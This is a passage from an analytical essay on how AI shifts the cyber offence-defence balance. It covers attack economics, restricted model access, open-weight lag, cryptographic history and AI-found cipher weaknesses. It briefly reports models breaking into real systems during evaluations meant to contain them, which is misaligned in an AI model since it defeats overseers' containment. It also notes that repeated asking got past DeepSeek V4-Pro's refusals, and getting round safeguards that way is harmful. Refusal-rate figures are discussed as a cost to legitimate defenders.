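This would take many more runs than anyone has published. To reliably detect a fall in the attacker's success rate from 50 to 30 per cent, by the usual statistical standards, testers would need about 93 contests at each of two levels of AI. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, running the attacker in all 186 contests would cost about $31,000. The defending agents would add to that, but it would be harder to build a network with users and interruptions realistic enough for the result to apply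 to a real company.

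## Who can afford and obtain the best AI

A large cloud company can have AI agents search its own network for weaknesses every night, and it has engineers to fix them. A town hospital may have three people who look after all its computers, none of whom works only on security. Suppose AI lowers the cloud company's chance of a serious break-in from 10 per cent a year to 2 per cent, and raises the hospital's from 2 to 10. The average of the two stays at 6 per cent, so it doesn't reflect either change.

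### Organisations that adopt security late

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call organisations *trailing-edge* if they rely on old software, have too few security staff and install patches late. They argue that most writing on the offence-defence balance assumes defenders behave like Google, which takes the risk of attack seriously and can change its defences quickly. Most organisations do neither. In a British government survey they cite, only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent required a second step at login, and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year.

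Large companies can lag behind too. On 6 March 2017, the maintainers of Struts, a free library for building websites, announced a serious flaw. The American credit agency Equifax patched most of its systems within days but missed one old web application, because it relied on employees to remember which software ran where. Chinese state hackers got in through it on 13 May, stayed for roughly eleven weeks and took records on about 148 million Americans. An internal audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory of the company's systems.

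Murphy and Stone, like Chauvin, think that skilled attackers used to leave many poorly defended organisations alone. Fear of arrest also held some attackers back. AI can do much of the work of an attack, coach beginners through the rest, and remove the personal habits that help investigators identify an attacker. They assume that AI keeps improving and that criminals can get models that will help them. Both assumptions have held up well, since Britain's NCSC now reports attackers using cheap open models.

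However, Murphy and Stone probably exaggerate how safe these organisations were before. They describe a world "remarkably *lacking* in damaging cyberattacks", but small businesses' risk of an incident had already doubled since 2008.

### When a target becomes worth attacking

Murphy and Stone make their economic argument in words, but a simple formula captures much of it. Let c be the cost of one attempt, p the chance that it succeeds, and V the amount a success brings in. The attempt pays if p × V is greater than c, so an attacker breaks even when

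V = c ÷ p

The AI costs in the table come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which estimates what two Chinese open-weight models cost for one long run on a simulated network. The cost of human labour and all the success rates are invented.

| Attacker and target | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Break-even payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled person, weak target | $2,000 | 10% | $20,000 |
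| GLM-5.2, weak target | $46 | 2% | $2,300 |
| GLM-5.2, better-protected target | $46 | 0.1% | $46,000 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, weak target | $1.19 | 0.1% | $1,190 |

Against a weak target, GLM-5.2 succeeds only a fifth as often as the skilled person in this comparison, but it needs only about a ninth of the payoff to break even. If installing security updates promptly and requiring a second login step cut its chance of success to 0.1 per cent, the attack is profitable only when the target is worth more than $46,000. Basic precautions like these can therefore still make a hospital unprofitable to attack.

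Besides breaking in, attackers have to negotiate ransoms and launder the money. If this takes $5,000 worth of time per successful attack, every figure in the last column rises by $5,000. AI can do some of this work too, as it did for the extortionist who used Claude to decide how much to demand. The payoff can also fall, for example if more victims refuse to pay.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to software with few users. Writing an exploit costs about the same whether ten organisations use the program or ten million, so attackers have concentrated on popular programs. If an attacker expects to make $500 from each organisation that uses a program, a $20,000 exploit breaks even at 40 organisations. If AI lowers the cost to $2,000, it breaks even at four. A booking system that only a few dozen clinics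 use could then be worth attacking.

If the hospital expects one attack in a hundred years, at a cost of $2 million, it should spend at most $20,000 a year to prevent it. If AI makes the same attack likely once in ten years, the hospital should be willing to spend up to $200,000 a year. Murphy and Stone fear that many organisations will notice the higher risk only after an attack, when everyone else is trying to hire the same few specialists. Even organisations that have the staff can take years to replace old systems.

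The hospital's calculation also leaves out much of the harm to its patients. Murphy and Stone therefore want people to be able to sue organisations that lose their data through careless security. They concede that this may not sway small organisations, and also propose subsidised security audits.

An AI tool that catalogues an organisation's machines might have found the application Equifax forgot, but somebody has to fit such a tool to each organisation's mix of systems. Small organisations benefit more easily from AI used by their suppliers, such as the cloud company that runs their email.

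### The cost of running the best models

Ordinary security software costs almost nothing to run on one more machine, which helps defenders who have many machines to protect. *Tipping the Scales* warns that AI may not work this way, because the strongest models do better the longer they run, and running them costs money. Defenders might be unable to afford long runs for all their systems, while a well-funded attacker could spend heavily on attacking a few valuable ones.

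At current prices, paying for AI is a smaller problem for the hospital than for organisations with many systems to search. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest simulated network cost $168. At that price, testing 1,000 networks of that size would cost $168,000, while an attacker who picked ten of them would pay $1,680. The hospital has only one network, and finding $168 would be easier than hiring someone to fix the problems the test revealed.

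Running costs matter more when spending more on a search keeps turning up more flaws, as it did with GPT-6 Sol in the Windows experiment. A rich state could then outspend a small software maker, but Microsoft could outspend most criminals. *Tipping the Scales* notes that the price of any level of AI ability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, while the newest models remain expensive. Poorer attackers and defenders can therefore eventually afford each new ability, but later than richer ones.

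### A head start for approved defenders

Developers can withhold a model even from organisations that can afford it. Anthropic, for example, limited Mythos Preview to Glasswing's partners to give defenders a head start.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers of access in August, based on the kind of work people do. Daybreak Blue, meant for most defenders, offers the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that normally block suspicious requests. Daybreak Red is for people whose authorised work includes writing exploits or testing defences by attacking them. It offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for this work and less likely to refuse it. Applicants for either tier must prove their identity and accept monitoring and limits on use.

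The head start lasts until attackers can get a comparable model. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because there were fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

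AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months between the best closed and open models means that the closed ones can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

Later tests of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, fit the estimate fairly well. CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI, evaluated the model jointly with AISI and found it significantly weaker than the newest closed models. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Its score was about level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier. Irregular's *Assessing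 Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggests that open models fall short more in reliability over long operations than in basic knowledge of security.

AISI warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open models will match the unusually large advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The estimate also predates GLM-5.3, so the lag may have changed.

A few months leaves little time for repairs. If open models had followed Mythos Preview by four to seven months, Glasswing's head start would have ended between early August and early November. By then, Anthropic knew of fixes for only a small share of the findings it had reported to open-source maintainers. The fix for PHP2Shell took 71 days, more than half of a four-month head start, and users took longer still to install it. Companies that can repair and update their own software quickly therefore gain the most from early access.

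### Defenders outside the circle

The hospital is not one of Glasswing's partners. When Microsoft uses the model to fix Windows, the hospital benefits only after it installs the fix, and there may be nobody searching its specialised medical software. If attackers move to code that has been searched less, as independent researchers did after Glasswing began, the hospital could end up worse off.

OpenAI has tried to reach more defenders. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that approved companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco can build OpenAI's models into products they sell to others. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion for subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services around the world. Split equally among 100,000 organisations, that would be $10,000 each, part of it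 as access to OpenAI's own products. This would pay for many AI searches but not for an employee to act on the results.

### Attackers who get the models anyway

Restricting access to a model does less to stop a major state, which can develop its own, steal a company's or buy access through a front. A developer can also use *distillation*, training a model on another model's answers. The Decoder reports that the American government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot AI of doing this with Anthropic's models. Even if true, the accusation doesn't show how much of the skill of Moonshot's Kimi K3 came from distillation. Keeping a model from the public should make distillation harder, because outsiders see fewer of the model's answers.

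Restrictions work better against criminals, who mostly use whatever is cheap and available. But the protection weakens as soon as any developer releases a comparable model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits, and notes that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, asking again a few times was enough to get it to comply.

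### Honest researchers who are refused

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI measured how often its own models completed advanced security requests, such as getting past a login or combining flaws into an exploit:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
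| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference on these requests because GPT-5.6 Sol refuses them even without the filters. Before GPT-5.6-Cyber, even researchers with OpenAI's approval to use its specialised model had more than two-fifths of these requests refused. The test used requests that resemble attacks, so it does not show that the ordinary model refuses 98 per cent of defensive work.

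OpenAI has good reason to be careful, since anyone who took over a Red account would get the same help as its owner. Since September, it has required individual members to use physical security keys. But refusals do the most harm once open models are good enough for attackers, who can then work without interruption while honest researchers wait for approval.

### Training agents to attack

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that developers' safeguards will not stop determined attackers and that defenders should therefore train AI agents to attack. Human red teams cannot imitate thousands of AI attackers at once.

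Under the proposal, researchers would build tests that cover every stage of an attack, then train agents on simulated networks. The strongest agents would work only on isolated copies of real systems, with a record of everything they did. Developers would use those records to train separate agents that can only detect attacks and repair flaws, and would release only these defensive agents to the public.

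Zhuo and colleagues consider the objections that criminals may avoid unreliable AI and that AI progress may stall. They reply that attackers have long adopted cheap tools that did not yet work well, and that counting on a stall would be reckless. Events since their paper appeared in February 2026 support both replies.

Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge a harder objection, that someone may misuse the attacking agents. They would limit the danger by controlling who can use the agents and what the agents can reach. That would help, but it is difficult to do reliably. The NSA failed to keep its exploits secret, and in the summer of 2026 several companies' models broke into real systems during evaluations that were supposed to contain them.

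OpenAI has adopted the attack training but not the strict confinement, and offers the trained models to approved customers for work on their own systems. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the newest model, from November, as trained to stay within the limits that researchers set. This should make accidents less likely, but a dishonest customer could set different limits. Keeping the models inside simulations would be safer, but they would then miss flaws that exist only in a customer's real network.

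### Paying for software that volunteers maintain

Murphy and Stone point out that a handful of volunteers or poorly funded developers often maintain software that millions of systems use. Before Heartbleed became public in 2014, the foundation that supported OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations. After the disclosure, about a dozen technology companies each pledged $100,000 a year for three years to OpenSSL and similar projects. Every company that uses a free library benefits from its repairs even if it doesn't pay for them, so each has a reason to let others pay. Public funding can get around this problem, as in Germany, where the government has paid for open-source maintenance through its Sovereign Tech Fund since 2022.

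AI companies have so far put much more into finding flaws than into paying the people who fix them. When Glasswing launched, Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and offered up to $100 million of free model use. By November, more than 4,400 of the flaws it had reported had no known fix. If each took a maintainer two days to fix, clearing the backlog would take about 40 years of full-time work and cost roughly $6 million at $150,000 a year. Some of the flaws are too minor to be worth fixing, while others would take much longer than two days.

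Even if the true cost were several times higher, the AI companies could easily afford it. People who know the code well enough are harder to find. Only a few developers understood the part of PHP behind PHP2Shell, and a newcomer would have needed months to learn it.

Maintainers also need time to check the help they receive. In 2024, a Microsoft engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years winning the trust of the project's one overworked maintainer before adding it. Regular pay would let more maintainers treat the work as a job and train successors, whereas a one-off grant for AI bug searches mostly gives them more reports to read.

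## What the history of cryptography shows

The contest over software flaws depends largely on money, staff and early access to AI. In cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, defenders won an advantage that hardly depends on any of these. A free messaging app can protect a conversation so well that even a rich intelligence service can't read what it intercepts and has to find another way in, such as breaking into one of the phones.

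### Why longer keys favour the defender

A cipher scrambles a message with a *key*, a secret number that the recipient needs to unscramble it. Someone who intercepts the message can try every possible key until one works, a method called *brute force*. Each bit added to the key doubles the number of possible keys, and therefore the attacker's work, but adds almost nothing to the defender's work.

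In 1977 the American government adopted a cipher called the Data Encryption Standard (DES). DES used 56-bit keys, of which there are about 72 million billion. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, showed that this was too few. Its machine, built for less than $250,000, tried about 90 billion keys a second and found a DES key in 56 hours.

With a 128-bit key, the same machine would need about 60 billion billion years on average. A billion machines, each a million times faster, would still need about 60,000 years. A defender who wants more protection can use a 256-bit key. In AES, the cipher that replaced DES in 2001, a 256-bit key takes about 40 per cent more computing than a 128-bit key and makes brute force 2^128 times harder.

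Faster computers don't remove the advantage that longer keys give defenders. If computers become 1,000 times faster, adding ten bits to the key cancels out what the attacker gains. Defenders who search software for flaws have no such remedy, because they have to keep finding the flaws that attackers find.

Websites also use *public-key* cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a key without first sharing a secret and lets one check the other's digital signature. The two most common kinds are RSA and elliptic curves. Both can be attacked by methods faster than brute force, so they need longer keys for the same protection.

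| System | Key length in bits | Approximate steps in the best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| AES | 128 | 2^128 |
| Elliptic curve | 256 | 2^128 |
| Elliptic curve | 384 | 2^192 |
| RSA | 2,048 | 2^112 |
| RSA | 3,072 | 2^128 |

These figures are for ordinary computers. A *quantum computer*, which uses quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster, could break RSA and elliptic curves at any practical key length if it were large enough, but nobody has built one that large.

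Nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't break RSA. People trust it because its security seems to depend on how hard it is to factor large numbers. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, notes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that people have studied that problem for about 350 years. The defender's advantage therefore lasts only until someone finds a much better method, and people are now using AI to look for one.

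### Enigma

The Allies read messages that the German army encrypted with the Enigma machine in the Second World War, even though the machine had about 159 billion billion settings, over 2,000 times as many as DES has keys. Polish mathematicians worked out the machine's wiring in late 1932 and gave their methods to Britain and France in July 1939. Enigma never encrypted a letter as itself, and many messages contained phrases that codebreakers could guess, such as the opening of a weather report. At Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, machines called bombes used these guesses to rule out huge numbers of settings at once.

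Germany would have changed its system if it had learned that the Allies were reading Enigma messages, so the Allies limited how they used what they read. Before attacking a supply convoy in the Mediterranean, for example, they often sent a reconnaissance plane for the crew to notice. German investigators looked into suspicious losses several times and concluded that Enigma was safe.

The Allies could still lose their access at any time. In February 1942 the German navy, which did not know that its messages were being read, added a fourth rotor to the machines on its U-boats in the Atlantic. Britain could not read the U-boats' messages for about ten months.

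A broken cipher can be harder to notice than a software exploit. An exploit runs on the victim's machine and may leave traces there, which is probably how a Chinese group copied the NSA's tools. Someone who decrypts an intercepted message leaves no trace on the sender's machine and mainly risks discovery by acting on the contents. The absence of known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a cipher is safe.

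### What IBM and the NSA knew about DES

IBM designed DES in the early 1970s with advice from the NSA. The cipher relies on small tables that replace one group of bits with another, and neither organisation would explain how IBM had chosen them. Many outsiders suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables.

In 1990 the Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a technique called *differential cryptanalysis*. The attacker has the target encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then works out the key from how the encrypted versions differ. The technique quickly broke FEAL, a Japanese cipher from the 1980s. The attack needed about 2^47 chosen messages to break DES, far too many to be practical.

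Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained why in 1994. The team had known of the technique by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. It kept this secret after talks with the NSA, because the technique worked against many other ciphers and the United States would have lost an advantage by publishing it. IBM and the NSA were therefore about 16 years ahead of the public. The secret protected users of DES but left users of other ciphers exposed to an attack they did not know about.

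The NSA also visibly weakened DES by pushing for a shorter key. It wanted 48 bits, IBM wanted 64, and they settled on 56. In 1977 the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a 56-bit key in about a day. A government could afford such a machine long before a civil liberties group could.

In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi published a different attack, which the designers of DES had apparently not prepared for despite their secret knowledge. The next year he used it to recover a DES key in 50 days on 12 workstations.

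The outsiders were wrong about the tables, but they had no way to check, and their distrust was reasonable. In 2013, leaked documents suggested that the NSA had put a backdoor into a later standard for generating random numbers, which some cryptographers had suspected since 2007.

### The encryption dispute of the 1990s

The American government treated strong encryption as a weapon and for years generally let companies export only products with keys of about 40 bits. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls with an 80-bit key. Under an arrangement known as *key escrow*, the government would keep a copy of every chip's key, split between two agencies, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves.

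Officials predicted that criminals and terrorists would become impossible to wiretap without such measures. Their opponents predicted that foreigners would write their own strong encryption, that American companies would lose sales, and that stored keys would attract thieves.

The technical objections soon proved right. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could get around Clipper's escrow while keeping its encryption. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used borrowed computers to break one of the 40-bit keys used by exported web browsers, which took him about eight days. Hardly anyone bought Clipper phones, and in January 2000 the government dropped most of its export limits.

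Officials were right that encryption would interfere with wiretaps, but they were too pessimistic about the next decade. American courts' yearly reports recorded no wiretap that encryption had defeated until 2012, when there were four. Since then, phones and messaging apps that even their makers can't unlock have become common, and police have lost access to some evidence they once could have obtained.

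The export limits on encryption also did damage long after they ended. In March 2015, researchers found that a flaw called FREAK let attackers force roughly a third of encrypted websites to use the old export keys. An attacker could break these keys in hours with about $100 of rented computing. The warning that attackers could exploit built-in access also came true, in a different form, in 2024, when Chinese hackers broke into American phone companies and reportedly reached the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. American officials then advised people to use encrypted messaging.

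### The weaknesses that AI found in 2026

AI began to produce new attacks on modern cryptography in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two that researchers found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The work took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The other speeds up an attack on a version of 128-bit AES that scrambles the data seven times instead of the standard ten. Neither attack affected a system in use.

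On 2 December the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, new methods meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

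In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Both companies had promptly told the American government and were withholding their methods. The weaknesses lie in the algorithm's mathematics, so they have always existed, and software makers can fix them only by changing the algorithm. The companies said that the findings were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect America's post-quantum standards.

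Britain had confirmed the discovery two days earlier. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said it was new and valid. Britain had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use it and said people should not worry about their bank accounts.

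Many people confused this discovery with a theoretical attack that Anthropic had published on 30 November. That attack concerns *lattices*, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. Bellovin points out that it would require a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe". The companies say the two findings are unrelated.

### Guessing which algorithms are affected

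Neither the companies nor the governments have named the affected algorithms. They also have not made clear whether the attacks break the algorithms or only weaken them (Johnson 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

The best clues come from the NSA's advice, which tells operators to remove several common methods but suggests that larger versions of established ones, such as 3,072-bit RSA, can serve for a while. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Valsorda also thinks the attack works on ordinary computers, since officials mentioned no advance in quantum computers that would make a quantum attack urgent. Bellovin reads the advice similarly and takes the acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI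 has made no progress on factoring.

This inference warrants caution. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the guidance does not describe the listed methods as broken, and that the NSA had not approved any of them for these networks, so it might have told operators to remove them even if none were broken. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Schneier heard from a reliable source that one widely used 256-bit curve was broken. But cryptographers call a system broken when any attack takes less work than expected, even if nobody could carry it out in practice.

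Longer keys might protect against some new attacks. If an attack cut the exponent in the number of steps by a quarter, breaking a 256-bit curve would take 2^96 steps instead of 2^128. That is still about a trillion times the number of DES keys, but perhaps too few for a secret that has to last decades. Breaking a 384-bit curve would still take 2^144 steps. Longer keys would not make up for an advance like the quantum attack, because the number of steps it needs grows only slowly with the length of the key.

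### Whether secrecy helps

Naming the algorithms would show attackers where to look, but withholding the names makes it harder for everyone else to decide what to replace first. Soghoian fears a rushed and costly migration that could take important systems offline, and notes that the experts who know the details are bound to secrecy. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, telling people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. If Valsorda and Bellovin are right, some people who follow this advice will replace RSA sooner than they need to.

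Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew. The DES case shows that the agency can be many years ahead of the public, but there is no public evidence that it was ahead here. Soghoian thinks the American process for deciding whether to disclose flaws probably doesn't cover weaknesses in mathematics.

The current secret is unlikely to last 16 years. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, but they have not said whether they found the same ones. Open-weight models have recently been only four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tasks. Nobody has published a similar estimate for cryptographic research, where the lag could be longer.

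This history matters for a current dispute that resembles the one in the 1990s. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the NSA is considering requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work with AI and limiting what commercial users can do. Technology companies and independent experts argue that controls on research would harm national security (Geller, 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*). The NSA has disputed reports that it asked companies to pause such research (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

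Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on common cryptography. Much of the disagreement is therefore about research inside the AI laboratories. Stopping that research would gain time only if nobody else were close to the same discoveries. It would also make defenders less likely to learn of the next weakness before an attacker uses it.

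### Why traffic recorded today may be read later

An adversary can copy an encrypted message now, store it cheaply and decrypt it once a better attack exists. Changing the cipher later does not protect the copied message. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose.

Codebreakers have sometimes read stored messages years after they were sent. During the Second World War, the Soviet Union reused some encryption keys that should have been used only once. American codebreakers worked on the stored Soviet messages until 1980 in a project called Venona. Their results helped identify the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs in 1949.

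The cryptographer Michele Mosca summarised the danger in a simple formula. Let x be the number of years that information has to stay secret, y the years until its owner changes to a safe cipher, and z the years until somebody can break the old one. The owner has a problem if

x + y > z

Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 20 years, needs five years to change its systems, and an attack arrives in 15 years. A record it sends today becomes readable five years too early, and one it sends just before the change, ten years too early. To avoid this, the hospital would have had to finish changing its systems five years ago. According to Bellovin, some of the NSA's secrets must last 75 years or more, which helps explain why the agency is in more of a hurry than most people need to be.

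Replacing digital signatures is less urgent in one respect, since nobody can use a future attack to forge a signature in the past. But many devices accept any update with a valid signature, and some have the method for checking signatures built into their hardware. Owners may have to replace those devices before an attack becomes possible.

### Moving to the new standards

Changing a cipher can take longer than installing a patch, because both ends of a connection have to support the new one. Researchers showed in 2004 that MD5, a method used in digital signatures, was broken. Eight years later, security companies discovered Flame, spyware that had been disguised as a Microsoft update using a weakness in MD5.

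The current move to post-quantum encryption has started early. NIST, which sets America's civilian standards, approved its first three post-quantum standards in 2024 and says it remains confident in them (NIST, 2026). Whitehouse estimates that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic. People whose phones and browsers update automatically will mostly get it without doing anything.

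Older and more specialised systems will take longer. In October 2026 NIST planned to discourage RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*) and disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, 2026, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*). It now intends to bring these dates forward. Britain has kept its target of moving the most important systems by the end of 2030, but Whitehouse stressed that this was not optional. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. New equipment for American national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

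The new mathematics could fail too. In 2022 two Belgian researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for the post-quantum standards, in about an hour on an ordinary computer, after it had survived years of public review. After its November result, Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the long-term future of the lattice standards. One precaution is to combine an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. This offers little extra protection if the old method is already broken, but it adds little overhead.

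Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green as arguing in July that AI had become good at finding weaknesses in cryptographic methods at an ideal moment, while people were still choosing the replacements. A weakness in HAWK is easy to fix before anyone relies on it, but the same weakness would be a disaster in a method already built into millions of cars.

### Removing a whole class of flaws

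Software defenders could gain a similar advantage by ruling out certain flaws instead of searching for them one at a time. The simplest way is to use a *memory-safe* language such as Rust, which stops a program from reading or writing memory it shouldn't. If the volunteer in the invented case had written the image library in Rust, the doctored picture would probably have made the program stop with an error instead of giving an attacker control of the phone.

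Memory errors have caused about 70 per cent of the serious flaws in Chrome and a similar share of the flaws that Microsoft fixes. Google began writing more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages, and the share of Android's flaws caused by memory errors fell from 76 per cent in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024. Google achieved this without rewriting most of the old code.

In 2025 Google reported finding one possible memory flaw in about five million lines of Rust, which it fixed before release. It estimated that Android's code in the older languages C and C++ had about 1,000 such flaws per million lines. The comparison somewhat overstates Rust's advantage, because people have had much longer to find flaws in the older code, but the difference is so large that this is unlikely to explain most of it.

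Memory safety does not prevent mistakes about what a program should allow. Log4Shell was a flaw in a library written in Java, a memory-safe language, and the criminals' exploit for skipping the second step of a login relied on a mistaken assumption about trust. Memory-safe programs can also depend on unsafe ones. People who write websites in PHP rarely have to think about memory, but PHP itself is written in C, which made PHP2Shell possible. AI could make it much cheaper to rewrite old C code, although somebody would have to check that the new version still does everything its users rely on.

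### Proving that a program is correct

In *formal verification*, programmers write a precise description of what the software should do, called a specification, and then a mathematical proof that the code always does it. A computer checks every step of the proof. Unlike testing, which can cover only some inputs, the proof covers all of them, so attackers can't find a flaw that it rules out, however hard they search.

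The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel that Australian researchers verified in 2009. They proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C match its specification, and found 144 mistakes in the code in the process. DARPA later supported tests of seL4 on an uncrewed Boeing helicopter. Hackers given full control of one part of the helicopter's computer could not break into the parts that flew the aircraft.

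Verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years, including the development of tools and methods. At the same rate per line, verifying the Linux kernel, which has roughly 40 million lines, would take about 92,000 person-years. Until recently, the effort required made proofs practical mainly for small programs that many others depend on. Firefox, for example, has used some verified cryptographic code since 2017.

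AI could considerably reduce the work of proving programs correct, because computers can check proofs automatically, which lets developers train models to write them. In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave AI models thousands of specifications and asked for programs proven to meet them. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, but only 27 per cent in Lean, which automates less. Most of the tasks were far smaller than a real program.

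Larger programs soon followed. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, who works on the programming language Lean, had Claude rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean. The result came with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original.

### What the proofs leave out

Another researcher, Kiran Gopinathan, then fuzzed Morrison's program. The fuzzer found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. It also found a way to make the program run out of memory through a part that nobody had verified. The proof was correct in both cases, but it didn't cover the code that failed.

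Proofs about seL4 likewise assume that the processor works as described. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processors that let one program infer another's secrets, partly from how long certain operations took. The original proof of seL4 did not cover timing.

The specification can also leave out something important. Researchers had proved that a central part of WPA2, the standard that protects most Wi-Fi networks, was secure. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef showed that an attacker could trick devices into reinstalling a key they had already used, which made some of their traffic readable. The attack did not contradict the proof, because the proof did not describe how devices install keys.

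Even with AI, a security proof can miss a flaw if the specification is incomplete. Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), warns that a machine-checked proof depends heavily on how people state the theorem, and that experts often have to check the statement themselves. If the specification for a login page doesn't say that every user must complete the second step, a model can prove the page correct even though it lets an attacker skip that step.

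Specifications are easiest to write for software with a narrow, stable purpose, such as a compression library or a cipher. A hospital's record system is much harder to specify because doctors need exceptions in emergencies and the rules change. The hospital could still benefit if its suppliers built the system on verified parts, but an attacker with a doctor's password could read the records without exploiting a flaw in any of those parts.

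## Why an exploit that may soon expire is tempting to use

Safer programming languages, proofs that code is correct, and new ciphers will take years to spread. Meanwhile, states hold stocks of exploits, and any exploit could stop working when somebody fixes the flaw it relies on. Using an exploit may reveal it, but a state has less reason to hold back if it may lose the exploit anyway.

Strategists disagree about whether to save an exploit that may soon expire or use it quickly. The political scientist Max Smeets recounts in *A matter of time* that Martin Libicki thought such a weapon, like surprise, is best saved for when it is most needed. Andrew Krepinevich, however, warned of pressure to "use it or lose it". In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) built a simple model in which either view can be right, depending on the exploit and the stakes.

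### The model

Each year the state learns the *stakes*, s, which are what it would gain by using the exploit that year. For future years, it knows only how likely each level of stakes is. *Stealth*, S, is the chance that the exploit will still work next year if the state uses it now. *Persistence*, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the state does not use it now. The discount rate, w, is what a gain of 1 next year is worth to the state today. V is the value of holding a working exploit at the start of a year, before the stakes are known.

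A state that uses the exploit gains s now and has a chance S of still holding it next year, which is worth s + wSV in total. A state that waits gains nothing now but has a better chance, P, of holding it next year, which is worth wPV. Using it is better when s + wSV is greater than wPV, or

s > w(P − S)V

P − S is how much using the exploit raises the risk of losing it. The right-hand side is therefore the expected loss from using the exploit, and the state should use it only when the stakes are higher than that loss.

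V depends in turn on how the state behaves. Suppose it uses the exploit whenever the stakes reach a threshold T. Let q be the chance of this in any year and G the average gain when it happens. Then

V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

and solving for V gives

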